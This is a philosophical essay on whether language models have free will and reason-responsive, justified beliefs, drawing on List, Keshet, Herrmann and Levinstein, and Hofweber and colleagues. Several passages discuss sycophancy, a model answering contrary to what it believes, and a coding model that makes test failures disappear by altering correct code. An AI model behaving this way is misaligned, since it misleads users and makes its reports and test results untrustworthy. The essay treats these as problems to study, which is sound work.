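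In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues report that, besides batch size, the number and version of the chips can change a model's responses significantly. The problem is worst for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the beginning can lead to a different chain of thought.

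Whether a model is deterministic depends on what we count as part of the system. The computer's state determines what each user will receive if we include every request it is processing, but the same input can lead to different texts if we include only one user's prompt. This variation has nothing to do with reasons, since nothing about Feynman explains why eight texts continued with "New York City". If a juror's verdict depended on how many other trials were going on in the courthouse, we would not think this gave her a choice.

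### List's three conditions for free will

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should not look for freedom in the details of the computation at all. On his account, anything that meets three conditions has free will:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
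- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List takes these conditions from distinctions people make in ordinary life and in court. A judge who asks whether a defendant acted of her own free will wants to distinguish a planned crime from harm done while sleepwalking. The judge does not ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or created her own character.

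The condition about alternatives seems to exclude a deterministic program, since its state at each moment allows only one next step. List replies that we can describe a computer at different levels. A low-level description covers every operation in its circuits, which together allow only one next step. A high-level description covers what the system represents and what it is trying to achieve. Many different low-level states fit the same high-level description, and they can lead to different actions. So an action that the complete state of the circuits rules out can still be possible given the full high-level description.

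List thinks free will requires alternatives at the level of agency. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could have picked any of several parties and picked one because of her preferences. They would not withdraw the explanation if they learned that her neurons were deterministic. List thinks that if the best explanation of an AI system's behavior has the same form, we have good reason to say that the system has alternatives too.

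An agent can have these alternatives and still be predictable. List dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at a restaurant, but he still chooses it. He says something similar about Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could "do no other". Luther could have taken back his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values. List could therefore say that a model running at temperature 0 has alternatives even though it gives the same verdict every time.

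The Feynman experiment illustrates List's point about levels, since the prompt left two continuations open while the full state of the computer left only one. It also shows how easily a less detailed description can leave several outcomes open, as a description of a slot machine does when it omits the inner workings. List therefore also requires that viewing the system as an agent explain it better than any alternative. He thinks a chess computer fails this test. Describing it as a rule that assigns one move to each position explains its play just as well as saying that it chooses the move it considers best.

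It is not obvious how a language model compares with the chess computer. We can describe the model as a rule that assigns probabilities to tokens, but nobody could use that rule to work out by hand what it will write about the trial. List suggests that we may attribute choice to a system when other explanations become practically infeasible. The agential explanation must also work, by letting us predict what the system will do when we change its information or its goals. Otherwise we would have to attribute choice to storms, because nobody can track every molecule in one. In an earlier draft, List (2024) asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system as an agent. The later version requires only good explanatory reasons, which is an easier standard to meet, although the agential explanation must still be clearly superior.

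### Martela's agents

List leaves open whether any current system has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applied List's conditions in a 2025 article and concluded that some do. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he considered two systems built around language models: Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. He thought both seemed to meet all three conditions.

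Martela says the systems have "functional free will". According to the summary of his article in Ethical Psychology (2025), he contrasts this with "physical free will", the ability to alter physical chains of causes, which the systems may lack. List agrees with most of this but rejects the contrast because it might suggest that functional free will is inferior. He thinks freedom is a property of agents and has no physical version.

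Voyager is a better candidate than a model that gives a one-word verdict, because it has many steps to pursue a goal. Suppose such an agent needs wood. With one seed it plans to walk north to the forest, and with another it plans to cut down the nearest tree. If it ends up with wood under nearly every seed, its goal explains the result much better than the random numbers do, although the random numbers explain the wording of each plan. Spitenik adds less because it is a fictional drone, and can only show what we would say about a real one that behaved the same way.

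### Keshet on sampling and choice

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are agents. His main conclusion is about moral responsibility, but part of his argument concerns sampling. The same prompt can lead to different outputs, but Keshet argues that the program does not choose between them, because it only selects from a distribution it has learned and does not deliberate or commit itself to a result. He argues that randomness makes the output uncertain but not free, since an action is free only if it is the agent's own.

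Keshet says the same about reasoning models. A program might generate several answers and return the most frequent one. He thinks this is still statistical selection, because the program does not recognise the answers as competing conclusions with reasons behind them. In the burglary example, a vote among 101 verdicts sampled at temperature 1 would almost always return "guilty". The vote removes most of the effect of chance, but it doesn't show that anything in the program understands why the fingerprint matters.

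Keshet says that free will depends on responding to reasons and on owning what one does, and that his view is compatible with compatibilism. So he and List agree that it doesn't matter whether the algorithm is deterministic, but they disagree about what else is necessary. Keshet requires states that mean something to the system itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C, for example, is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. He thinks a language model's outputs are similar. He also argues that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs may help us predict it without showing that it has any.

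That objection has more force against Daniel Dennett, who defined an intentional system as anything we can usefully predict in this way. List treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. Keshet would have to show that the evidence is misleading in this case.

One of Keshet's reasons for thinking so is that training teaches a model to predict the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, in which the model learns to continue existing text, but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The probabilities in a model trained this way therefore depend partly on which of its own answers succeeded. Thinking Machines Lab describes one such run on mathematical problems in which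 small numerical differences between the software that sampled the answers and the software that trained on them went uncorrected, and the model's performance collapsed partway through. Keshet could reply that success at mathematics doesn't give a system commitments either, but he can't support this just by describing how models learn to predict text.

### One model, one prompt, two seeds

We can test these views on the burglary example. We run the same model on the same prompt with two seeds, A, which draws 0.41, and B, which draws 0.78. We then add an expert's testimony that the fingerprint belonged to the window cleaner. Suppose this changes the scores to 0 for "guilty", 2 for "innocent" and 1 for "unsure". At temperature 1, a draw below 0.09 now gives "guilty", one between 0.09 and 0.76 gives "innocent", and anything higher gives "unsure".

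| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence, temperature 1 | "guilty" | "innocent" |
| With the expert's testimony, temperature 1 | "innocent" | "unsure" |
| Original evidence, temperature 0 | "guilty" | "guilty" |
| With the expert's testimony, temperature 0 | "innocent" | "innocent" |

With the original evidence at temperature 1, the model could have answered "innocent" instead of "guilty", in the sense that another seed would have produced that answer. But the model's computation from the evidence was the same in both runs. The runs differed only in the random number drawn, 0.41 or 0.78, which didn't depend on the prompt.

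List's condition of causal control explains what is missing. He says an intention is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have performed the action without the intention, and would still have performed it with the same intention in similar circumstances. For example, if he intends to vote "yes" in a committee, he raises his arm, and he would still have raised it if the room had been slightly warmer.

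Suppose that when the model gives "guilty" the highest score, its state is something like an intention to answer "guilty". At temperature 1, the second requirement fails, because the same state produces "innocent" with seed B. At temperature 0, the state produces "guilty" with either seed, and different evidence produces a different answer. At temperature 0.5, the state produces "guilty" 87% of the time, which puts this case between the other two. List allows that free will may come in degrees, and on his account of control, the model has more control when there is less randomness.

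Martela's version of the condition gives the same result. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, it requires that an agent's actions come from its own states or intentions, and not be random or forced on it from outside. A verdict that depends on which seed the program used is partly random in this sense.

The test therefore supports Keshet's claim that sampling is not choosing, but not his further claim that the model has no control based on reasons. The expert's testimony changes the answer at temperature 0, where no sampling takes place. Whether the model is responding to a reason or only to a change in the input depends on what it represents about the trial, which we can't learn from two seeds.

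### Why randomness adds no control

*AI doesn't have free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that inputs, weights and any random numbers completely determine what a model produces. A commenter asks whether free will might come from the randomness. The table suggests it could not. The program computes the scores deterministically from the evidence. Only the random draw leaves more than one verdict open, and it doesn't depend on the evidence.

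Replacing the seeds with radioactive decay would make the model's future open in the strict sense that incompatibilists care about, but the draws would be just as unrelated to the fingerprint. Someone who thought this model was free and the seeded one was not would have to say that its freedom came from the source of a number between 0 and 1, even though nobody could tell the two models apart by reading their verdicts.

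Philosophers have long made a similar objection to libertarian accounts of human freedom. If nothing about a person settles which of two things she does, her doing one rather than the other seems to be a matter of luck. List calls his position compatibilist libertarianism because it combines determinism at the physical level with alternatives at the level of agency. Ville Kokko's *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because placing the indeterminism at a higher level doesn't explain how it could be compatible with free will. List's best reply is that his third condition requires control as well as alternatives. But then control has to come from the connection between an agent's reasons and her actions, which the alternatives do nothing to strengthen.

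Randomness does less damage when it comes early in a process. Suppose a reasoning model writes a paragraph about the trial before it gives a verdict. The paragraph begins with the fingerprint under seed A and the stolen goods under seed B. Once the model has written that the evidence proves guilt, the scores for the three verdicts might be 8, 1 and 0. The probability of "guilty" is then above 0.998, so nearly any draw gives the same verdict. Human thinking may work like this too. It may be chance that a juror thinks of the fingerprint before the stolen goods, but her conclusion need not be, because her control comes from how she responds to each consideration.

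### What reruns can show about a mistake

If "could have answered otherwise" means that the same complete state could have led to a different answer, then no deterministic model could have done so, whatever its temperature. But the phrase can also refer to a working ability that sometimes fails. In that sense, a model that answered incorrectly might have been able to answer correctly. The accountant who forgot to carry a 1 had such an ability, but we could only infer it from her other sums, whereas we can test a model repeatedly and count how often it answers correctly.

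Suppose a model gets a multiplication problem wrong. If the correct token had the highest score but random sampling picked another, the model will get the problem right at temperature 0 and with most other seeds, so the mistake is more like a slip of the pen than an error in reasoning. If the wrong token had the highest score, a different seed will occasionally produce the right answer, but only by luck.

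In the second case we also have to change the problem. If the model multiplies hundreds of similar pairs of numbers correctly, and gets this pair right when the question is worded a little differently, it has the capacity to multiply them and failed to use it here. If it fails on nearly every similar pair, it lacks that capacity, even if one of a thousand sampled answers turns out to be right.

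## Do language models have beliefs that respond to reasons?

Running a model many times can show that it can multiply, or that it usually answers "guilty" when given the summary of the burglary trial. This doesn't show that it believes the defendant is guilty. The model might produce a verdict the way a thermometer produces a reading, without having a belief that could be justified or unjustified. So we first need to know what a belief in a language model would be and how to find one. Then we can ask whether such beliefs change for good reasons, or only because someone has reworded the question or insisted on a different answer.

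### Looking for beliefs inside a model

One way to find out what a person believes is to offer her bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if a defendant is guilty than if he is innocent presumably thinks he is more likely to be guilty. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read all the numbers inside a model while it processes a sentence, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks when generating text.

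Researchers often search for such a representation with a probe, a small separate program. The probe receives some of the numbers the model computes while reading a sentence, but not the sentence itself. They train it on sentences they know to be true or false, then test whether it can tell which new ones are true. This is a little like using brain scans to tell whether people believe what they are reading.

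A probe might pick up something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal state as belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Try the probe on settled facts |
| Coherence | The state fits together logically and does not depend on phrasing | Compare sentences with their negations, combinations and paraphrases |
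| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks truth in every subject | Train the probe on cities and test it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Alter the state and see whether the answers change as expected |

The first condition requires beliefs to be true rather than reasonable, so a state could meet all four conditions without being justified. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness might be more philosophically appealing, since anyone who controls a model's training data could trick it into terrible beliefs, much as the police could mislead the careful juror by planting evidence. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well.

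Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built probes that sorted true sentences from false ones very well, but their dataset had no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

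Coherence is easier to test in one respect, because we don't need to know the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't be confident that it is both. But many things besides belief are coherent. For example, a state that marked which claims most Westerners believe could pass a coherence test nearly as well as one that marked which claims the model believes.

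Some evidence also counts against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the pattern that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence because better methods might find a pattern that simple probes miss.

The fourth condition, use, matters most here because something can contain many truths without believing them, as a dictionary does. Marks and Tegmark tested for use by asking a model whether a statement was true and altering the numbers that seemed to mark it as true. If such changes reliably make the model's answers worse, it was probably using those numbers to represent truth. But judging whether a statement is true is an unusually simple task. In most conversations, a model's answer also depends on what it is trying to do, and researchers don't understand models well enough to say what a given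 belief should lead a model to write. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four conditions. If none does, they think describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Beliefs also come in strengths, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers from 0 to 1. A model computes plenty of probabilities, but they concern which token comes next, not whether the defendant is guilty. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", where *p* is any claim. Add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total *as*(*p*). Do the same for the replies that disagree and call that total *ds*(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is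 then

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose we ask a model whether the defendant is guilty, and replies meaning "yes" have a total probability of 0.45 and those meaning "no" 0.15. The other 0.40 belongs to replies such as "I can't give legal advice." The formula excludes these and gives a credence of 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If it included them, a model that often declined to answer would get low credences for every claim.

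The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences are consistent with each other. We could ask the same model whether the defendant is *not* guilty and get 0.60, although the two numbers should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model has both credences and that the inconsistency counts against its rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein would take the same result as a reason to doubt that we have found a belief. The disagreement is partly one of degree, since nobody's credences are perfectly consistent, but we could learn little about what the model believed from a measure that changed with every rewording.

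The formula also measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. They acknowledge that it would fail for a model that had learned to answer contrary to its beliefs. It would also fail for a model that had its own view but agreed with whatever the user seemed to think.

### Why coherence norms might apply only to some models

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of rationality apply to some language models but not to others. A model the norms apply to can be irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs. The other models are like toasters, which they call "arational" because the norms don't apply to them.

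Their argument relies on the idea that beliefs, unlike imaginings, are correct only if they are true. So a state that represents the world is a belief only if being false would make it defective.

Falsehood isn't in itself a defect in a model that has only learned to continue existing text. Suppose the obvious suspect turns out to be innocent in most of the crime stories it learned from. It should then predict an innocent suspect in the next story, even if obvious suspects in real cases are usually guilty. Hofweber and colleagues allow that the model may build an internal picture of the world to help it predict text, but they argue that the picture only needs to produce good predictions.

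Further training can change this. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce higher-rated answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states may then be beliefs. They say the same about models that developers deliberately train on true text, and about models connected to the world through something like a camera.

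Once a system aims at truth, coherence follows. The world contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs can't all be correct. For credences there is a mathematical argument due to James Joyce. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which takes the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. The model above had a credence of 0.75 in guilt and 0.60 in its denial. Compare these with 0.575 and 0.425, which add up to 1:

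| | Score if he is guilty | Score if he is not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Credences of 0.75 and 0.60 | 0.0625 + 0.36 = 0.4225 | 0.5625 + 0.16 = 0.7225 |
| Credences of 0.575 and 0.425 | 0.1806 + 0.1806 = 0.3612 | 0.3306 + 0.3306 = 0.6612 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not he did it. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. So anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to avoid incoherent credences, even if it can't control what it believes.

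This is a good argument about models that aim at truth, but it is harder to say which models do. As Hofweber and colleagues recognise, raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they may also reward answers they find agreeable. Herrmann and Levinstein say this kind of training teaches models to tell users what they want to hear. If so, a model's states may aim both at truth and at pleasing the user, and these aims conflict whenever the user is wrong.

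Learning from incoherent text creates another conflict, because a tuned model that contradicts itself may be either failing to keep its beliefs coherent or accurately predicting text by people who disagree with one another. To separate these explanations, Hase and several of the same researchers trained a new model from scratch in 2024 on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was, which they take as evidence that rational norms have some effect on models. But a model that merely copied its training text would also be more incoherent when the text was, so the result seems to fit either explanation.

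### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of belief into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act on what they represent. They argue that models do represent the world, because they satisfy each of the main theories of representation. These theories variously require that an internal state carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a selection process such as evolution.

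One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no description of the board. The researchers could still use a probe to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Every game starts with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model did just as well in those games, so it evidently hadn't just memorised which moves follow which.

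It is less clear whether models have the right dispositions to act. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. On this view, it desires what its actions tend to bring about and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Representationalists also require an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing behaviour.

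Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence for dispositions of this kind in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that a version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers as the proposer after it had played as the responder. Newer systems that write software provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. We would naturally say that such a system believed the program would work and changed its mind when the test failed.

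Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds. A small change in how we ask a question can make a model behave very differently. If the burglary model voted "guilty" when we asked for "a verdict" and "innocent" when we asked for "your decision", it would be hard to say what it believed.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that the one playing chess today needn't agree with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. This would explain differences between conversations, but an agent could still be unstable within a single conversation. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it writes differs from what it believes. Its answers would then be a poor guide to its beliefs, so defending this reply would require independent evidence of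 what the model believed. A probe that met Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions could provide it.

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the more cautious term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the corresponding belief, whether or not it really has one. Interpretationists may see little difference between beliefs and quasi-beliefs, while other philosophers can use the term without accepting that models have minds. We can test whether a model's quasi-belief about the defendant changes when the evidence does. But even if it does, we can't conclude from this that the model is answerable. If answerability requires that someone has settled a question for herself, as Hieronymi thinks, it isn't enough that we can interpret her as having done so.

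### Does a believer have to respond to norms as norms?

Some philosophers think that no amount of evidence about behaviour could show that current models have beliefs. Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes the views that belief has no norms, that it has a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense, and that it has a more substantial norm. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either of the last two is right, language models are incapable of belief because of how they are built. Papineau, who denies that belief has norms of its own, could accept this argument and still think that models have beliefs.

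Hofweber and colleagues also start from a norm of belief, but conclude that some models may have beliefs. They think the norm applies to a state because of what the state is for. Their opponents think a believer must also recognise the norm. A heart, for example, is for pumping blood and can do so badly, but it doesn't recognise that it ought to pump.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses a distinction from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom to explain what language models might lack. They distinguish following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. People learn to use language by being corrected. When a parent tells a child that a whale isn't a fish, she treats the child as having made a claim, which he now has to defend or take back. According to Sambrotta, training a model only adjusts which words it tends to produce. The model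 may write "so the defendant is probably innocent" where that conclusion follows, but it conforms to statistical patterns and doesn't respond to norms of inference *as* norms. He thinks this is a difference in kind that better performance wouldn't remove.

*Do LLMs Speak?* offers a way to answer this argument by distinguishing norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible ones. A norm-sensitive system tracks norms and adjusts when its output violates them. A norm-responsible system also recognises that the norms bind it and treats what it says as its own commitment. Leighton, the paper's author, thinks that language models have the first capacity and entirely lack the second. He also thinks they have no beliefs, so he is defending their place in conversation, not their minds. But the distinction is useful for belief too, because a system might respond to reasons without treating its conclusions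 as its own commitments.

In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. We can see that it has followed the conversation and repaired a misunderstanding without deciding whether it feels bound by a norm of relevance.

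Sambrotta would say that this is still only conformity to a pattern. He is right that one suitable reply proves very little. But if the model kept responding correctly to corrections it had never encountered, including ones that went against the most common pattern in its training text, we would need to know what else would show that it was following a rule. Sambrotta answers that the model would have to be able to undertake commitments and be held accountable for them. That is a plausible condition for making an assertion in the full sense, but it seems too strict for belief, for the same reason that Buleandra's view did. The two-year-old who thinks the moon is following the car can't commit herself to defending this, yet she has been misled by how things look.

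If Sambrotta assumes that believers must already be answerable, the argument also can't establish that models aren't answerable. We can avoid this circularity by first asking whether a model responds to evidence, and later asking whether it takes ownership of its beliefs. A careful juror does both, but she could presumably respond to fingerprint evidence before she had any view about her duty to do so.

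### Must a believer be able to change its mind?

Grace Helton has argued that you believe something only if you are able to give it up. As Goldstein and Levinstein report her argument, you believe something only if you ought to give it up when you get strong evidence against it, and "ought" implies "can". This would exclude the conviction of the juror with the lesion, which many people would still call a belief.

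The argument seems to exclude language models as well, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from what they read during a conversation. A model often does a task better when it is given a few examples. Xie and colleagues (2021) studied whether GPT-2 could work out the hidden idea connecting several examples, and compared its answers with an ideal reasoner's. GPT-2 learned quickly and improved with more examples, much as the ideal reasoner would.

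A model's weights are something like a person's standing beliefs, which she has even while asleep, and the numbers it computes during a conversation are like the beliefs she has in mind at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a model could have beliefs of the second kind even if Helton is right. On this view, the burglary model has no standing belief about the defendant, but it may form a belief of the second kind when it reads the summary.

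Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful about revision. Under conditionalisation, the usual rule for changing credences, your new credence in a claim should equal your old credence in it on the assumption that the new evidence is true. If the careful juror thought there was a 20% chance of guilt supposing that the fingerprint was the window cleaner's, her credence in guilt should be 20% once she learns that it was. Hofweber and colleagues think this rule doesn't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what counts as evidence for a model. People get evidence by perceiving things or by learning from others, and a language model has no perception.

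It isn't obvious that a model needs perception to respond to reasons. The jurors didn't see the burglary either, and they learned about the fingerprint from witnesses. An expert's testimony added to the prompt gives the model evidence in the same way. Hofweber and colleagues have a stronger case when they discuss engineers who edit a model's weights to replace a false belief with a true one. The engineers change the model from outside, which is more like surgery than persuasion. Hofweber and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiments with artificial text, existing editing methods fell far short of what an ideal reasoner would do. Those experiments tested the editing methods, not how well a model responds to testimony.

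Leighton also doubts that models revise their beliefs when corrected. Suppose a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model agrees and apologises. Asked again in a new conversation, it may answer "Sydney". Leighton concludes that "no genuine revision occurred". But a person with severe amnesia could learn over breakfast that the capital is Canberra, reason from that all morning, and wake up the next day thinking it was Sydney. It seems more accurate to say that she revised her belief and then lost the revision. Leighton's example does give a good reason not to rely on a model to remember corrections.

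He doesn't think giving a model access to old conversations would be enough, because retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as treating it as a commitment. He describes a model that reasons to the conclusion "action A is correct" and then, when someone changes the framing, reasons to the opposite conclusion without detecting the conflict. This problem is more serious than forgetting because, even if the model remembers its earlier answer, it has responded to wording if the new framing adds no relevant information.

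### Evidence and pressure

We also can't tell from the apology about Canberra whether the model responded to a fact about Australia or to the user's displeasure. Developers train chatbots partly on the preferences of human raters, and Leighton notes that raters have favoured answers that admit mistakes. A model can therefore learn to write "You're right, I apologize" when a user says it is wrong. This habit is good when the user is correct, but otherwise it produces what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear.

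In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a mechanism responds to reasons if it is receptive to them, meaning able to recognise them, and reactive to them, meaning able to act on them. Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that current models already show some of this responsiveness. Developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule can determine how much of the truth to tell. Sekatskaya thinks a model can manage such cases only by tracking what its users want, and suggests that a system able to respond to other people's reasons could also respond to its own.

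This shows that models are sensitive to something about people's reasons, but even a sycophantic model is sensitive to what its user wants. The reasons relevant to belief are evidence. A model that praised every novel whose author seemed anxious would be responding to its users' wishes, not to the quality of the novels. Sekatskaya's standard is also easy to meet, since a model could satisfy weak reactivity by changing its answer for a good reason once.

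In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tested what a model does when someone challenges its reasons. He took a short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. He then challenged it by making the model discuss the question in morally loaded terms and by telling it to suppose that a study's finding clashed with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly withdraw what it had said. Muhammad concluded that people can use such explanations as tools in reasoning, but that the model isn't yet clearly a participant in that reasoning.

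This is one answer from one model, and people often fail to withdraw claims cleanly too. The test is still a good one because it separates receptivity (recognising a reason) from reactivity (acting on it). If a model writes that a finding would undermine its argument and then repeats the conclusion unchanged, it has apparently recognised a reason and failed to act on it, although what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. If the conclusion had other support, the model could reasonably keep it and give up only the premise.

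The examples so far give a mixed picture:

| Example | Receptivity | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 improves with more examples | Yes, on a simple task | Yes |
| A coding system tries again after a failed test | Probably, if the changes address the failure | Yes |
| ChatGPT makes better offers after playing the other role | Unclear, since earlier text may affect it in other ways | Its behaviour changes, perhaps not for a reason |
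| A chatbot accepts a correction about Canberra | Unclear, since the user supplies both a fact and pressure | Yes, within the conversation |
| Claude Sonnet considers an unwelcome finding | Apparently | Doubtful |

The most persuasive case of a model revising its view is when it corrects its code after a failed test. A failed test puts no social pressure on the model, so a model that finds and corrects the error is not just being polite. We would still want to know what it does when the test itself is faulty. A good programmer would sometimes distrust the test, while a model that had only learned to make errors disappear might change a correct program.

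### A test for responding to reasons

A single change of answer can't show that a model responds to reasons, because some other feature of the prompt could always have caused it. We need to vary the evidence, the wording and the pressure separately. Imagine two models that both start with a credence of 0.75 that the defendant is guilty, measured by Hofweber's formula. Each test starts from the original prompt and adds one thing. The numbers are invented to show the pattern.

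| What we add | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An expert testifies that the fingerprint was the window cleaner's | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The same testimony in different words | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| An expert testifies about a fingerprint in an unrelated case | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| The user writes, "Are you sure? I think he's innocent." | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| A second expert confirms that the print was the defendant's, and the user says he is innocent | 0.85 | 0.35 |

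Model B lowers its credence whenever a prompt mentions an expert and a fingerprint, and lowers it even more when the user disagrees. The first row alone doesn't reveal this, because there both models seem to have understood the expert. Model A's credence changes when the evidence changes, by about the same amount however we phrase it, and barely changes in response to a doubt that comes with no support. The last row is especially useful because the evidence and the pressure point in opposite directions.

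Model A shouldn't ignore people's opinions altogether, because they can be evidence, particularly when the person has information the model lacks. If the user were the detective on the case, her belief that the man was innocent might deserve a lot of weight, but asking "Are you sure?" five times would add no evidence. Training a model never to change its answer would also eliminate sycophancy. That model would do well in the fourth row but fail the first, because it would be about as responsive to reasons as the juror with the lesion.

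The results also have to form an understandable pattern across cases. It would be strange if Model A treated the window cleaner's fingerprint as a reason for doubt but not a receipt for the stolen goods. Testers can check this more thoroughly for a model than for a person. They can hold the weights fixed, which reduces dispute about whether the same mechanism is at work, and they can run thousands of altered trials without the model remembering earlier ones.

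Model A might still get the right results in the wrong way. To check, researchers could look for an internal state that represents whose fingerprint it was, and change that state without changing the prompt. If the credence in guilt then fell as it does when an expert gives the testimony, the model would be using what it represents about the fingerprint. This is Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, applied to a piece of evidence. Meeting it would not satisfy Sambrotta, who thinks a system can have all the right dispositions without grasping a norm. But it would meet most of what a compatibilist requires for a juror's belief to respond to reasons.

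We should also run the trial again with only the defendant's address changed. If an address in a poorer part of town raises Model A's credence from 0.75 to 0.90, the model has something in common with the prejudiced juror, even though it handled the expert's testimony well.

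## Can a language model's belief be justified?

A model may respond well to evidence in general and still give a particular answer for a bad reason. Suppose a user asks a model whether she can take the antibiotic clarithromycin with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The model correctly replies that she should not, because clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, which can then build up and damage her muscles. Let us assume that the model believes this, or at least has a quasi-belief in Chalmers's sense. Whether the belief is justified depends on what justification is, and only some theories of justification make freedom relevant.

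| Theory | When the warning is justified | Does freedom matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | A process that usually yields true beliefs produced it | No |
| Evidentialism | The model's evidence supports it, and the model holds it because of that evidence | No |
| Duty-based view | The model violated no intellectual duty | Yes, if duties require freedom |
| Reflective view | The model grasps why the warning is well founded | Only if grasping a reason requires freedom |

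### Which process has to be reliable?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) quotes Alvin Goldman's definition of reliability as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". To apply this definition, we have to say which process produced the warning, and we can describe that process in many ways. The percentages below are invented.

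| Description of the process | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering any question | 85% |
| Answering questions about medicines | 92% |
| Saying whether two common drugs interact | 97% |
| Answering this exact prompt with fully deterministic software | 100% |

Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too. When a pharmacist recalls the interaction, we can describe what she is using as memory, memory for facts about drugs, or memory at the end of a long shift, and these may have different success rates.

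The narrowest description can't be right. If the software always gives the same reply to this prompt, the process is right either every time or never, so all of the model's true beliefs would be justified and none of its false ones. But false beliefs can be justified, as the careful juror's belief would be if the police had planted the fingerprint. The broadest description also fails, because a model's mistakes about chess openings have little to do with what it writes about antibiotics.

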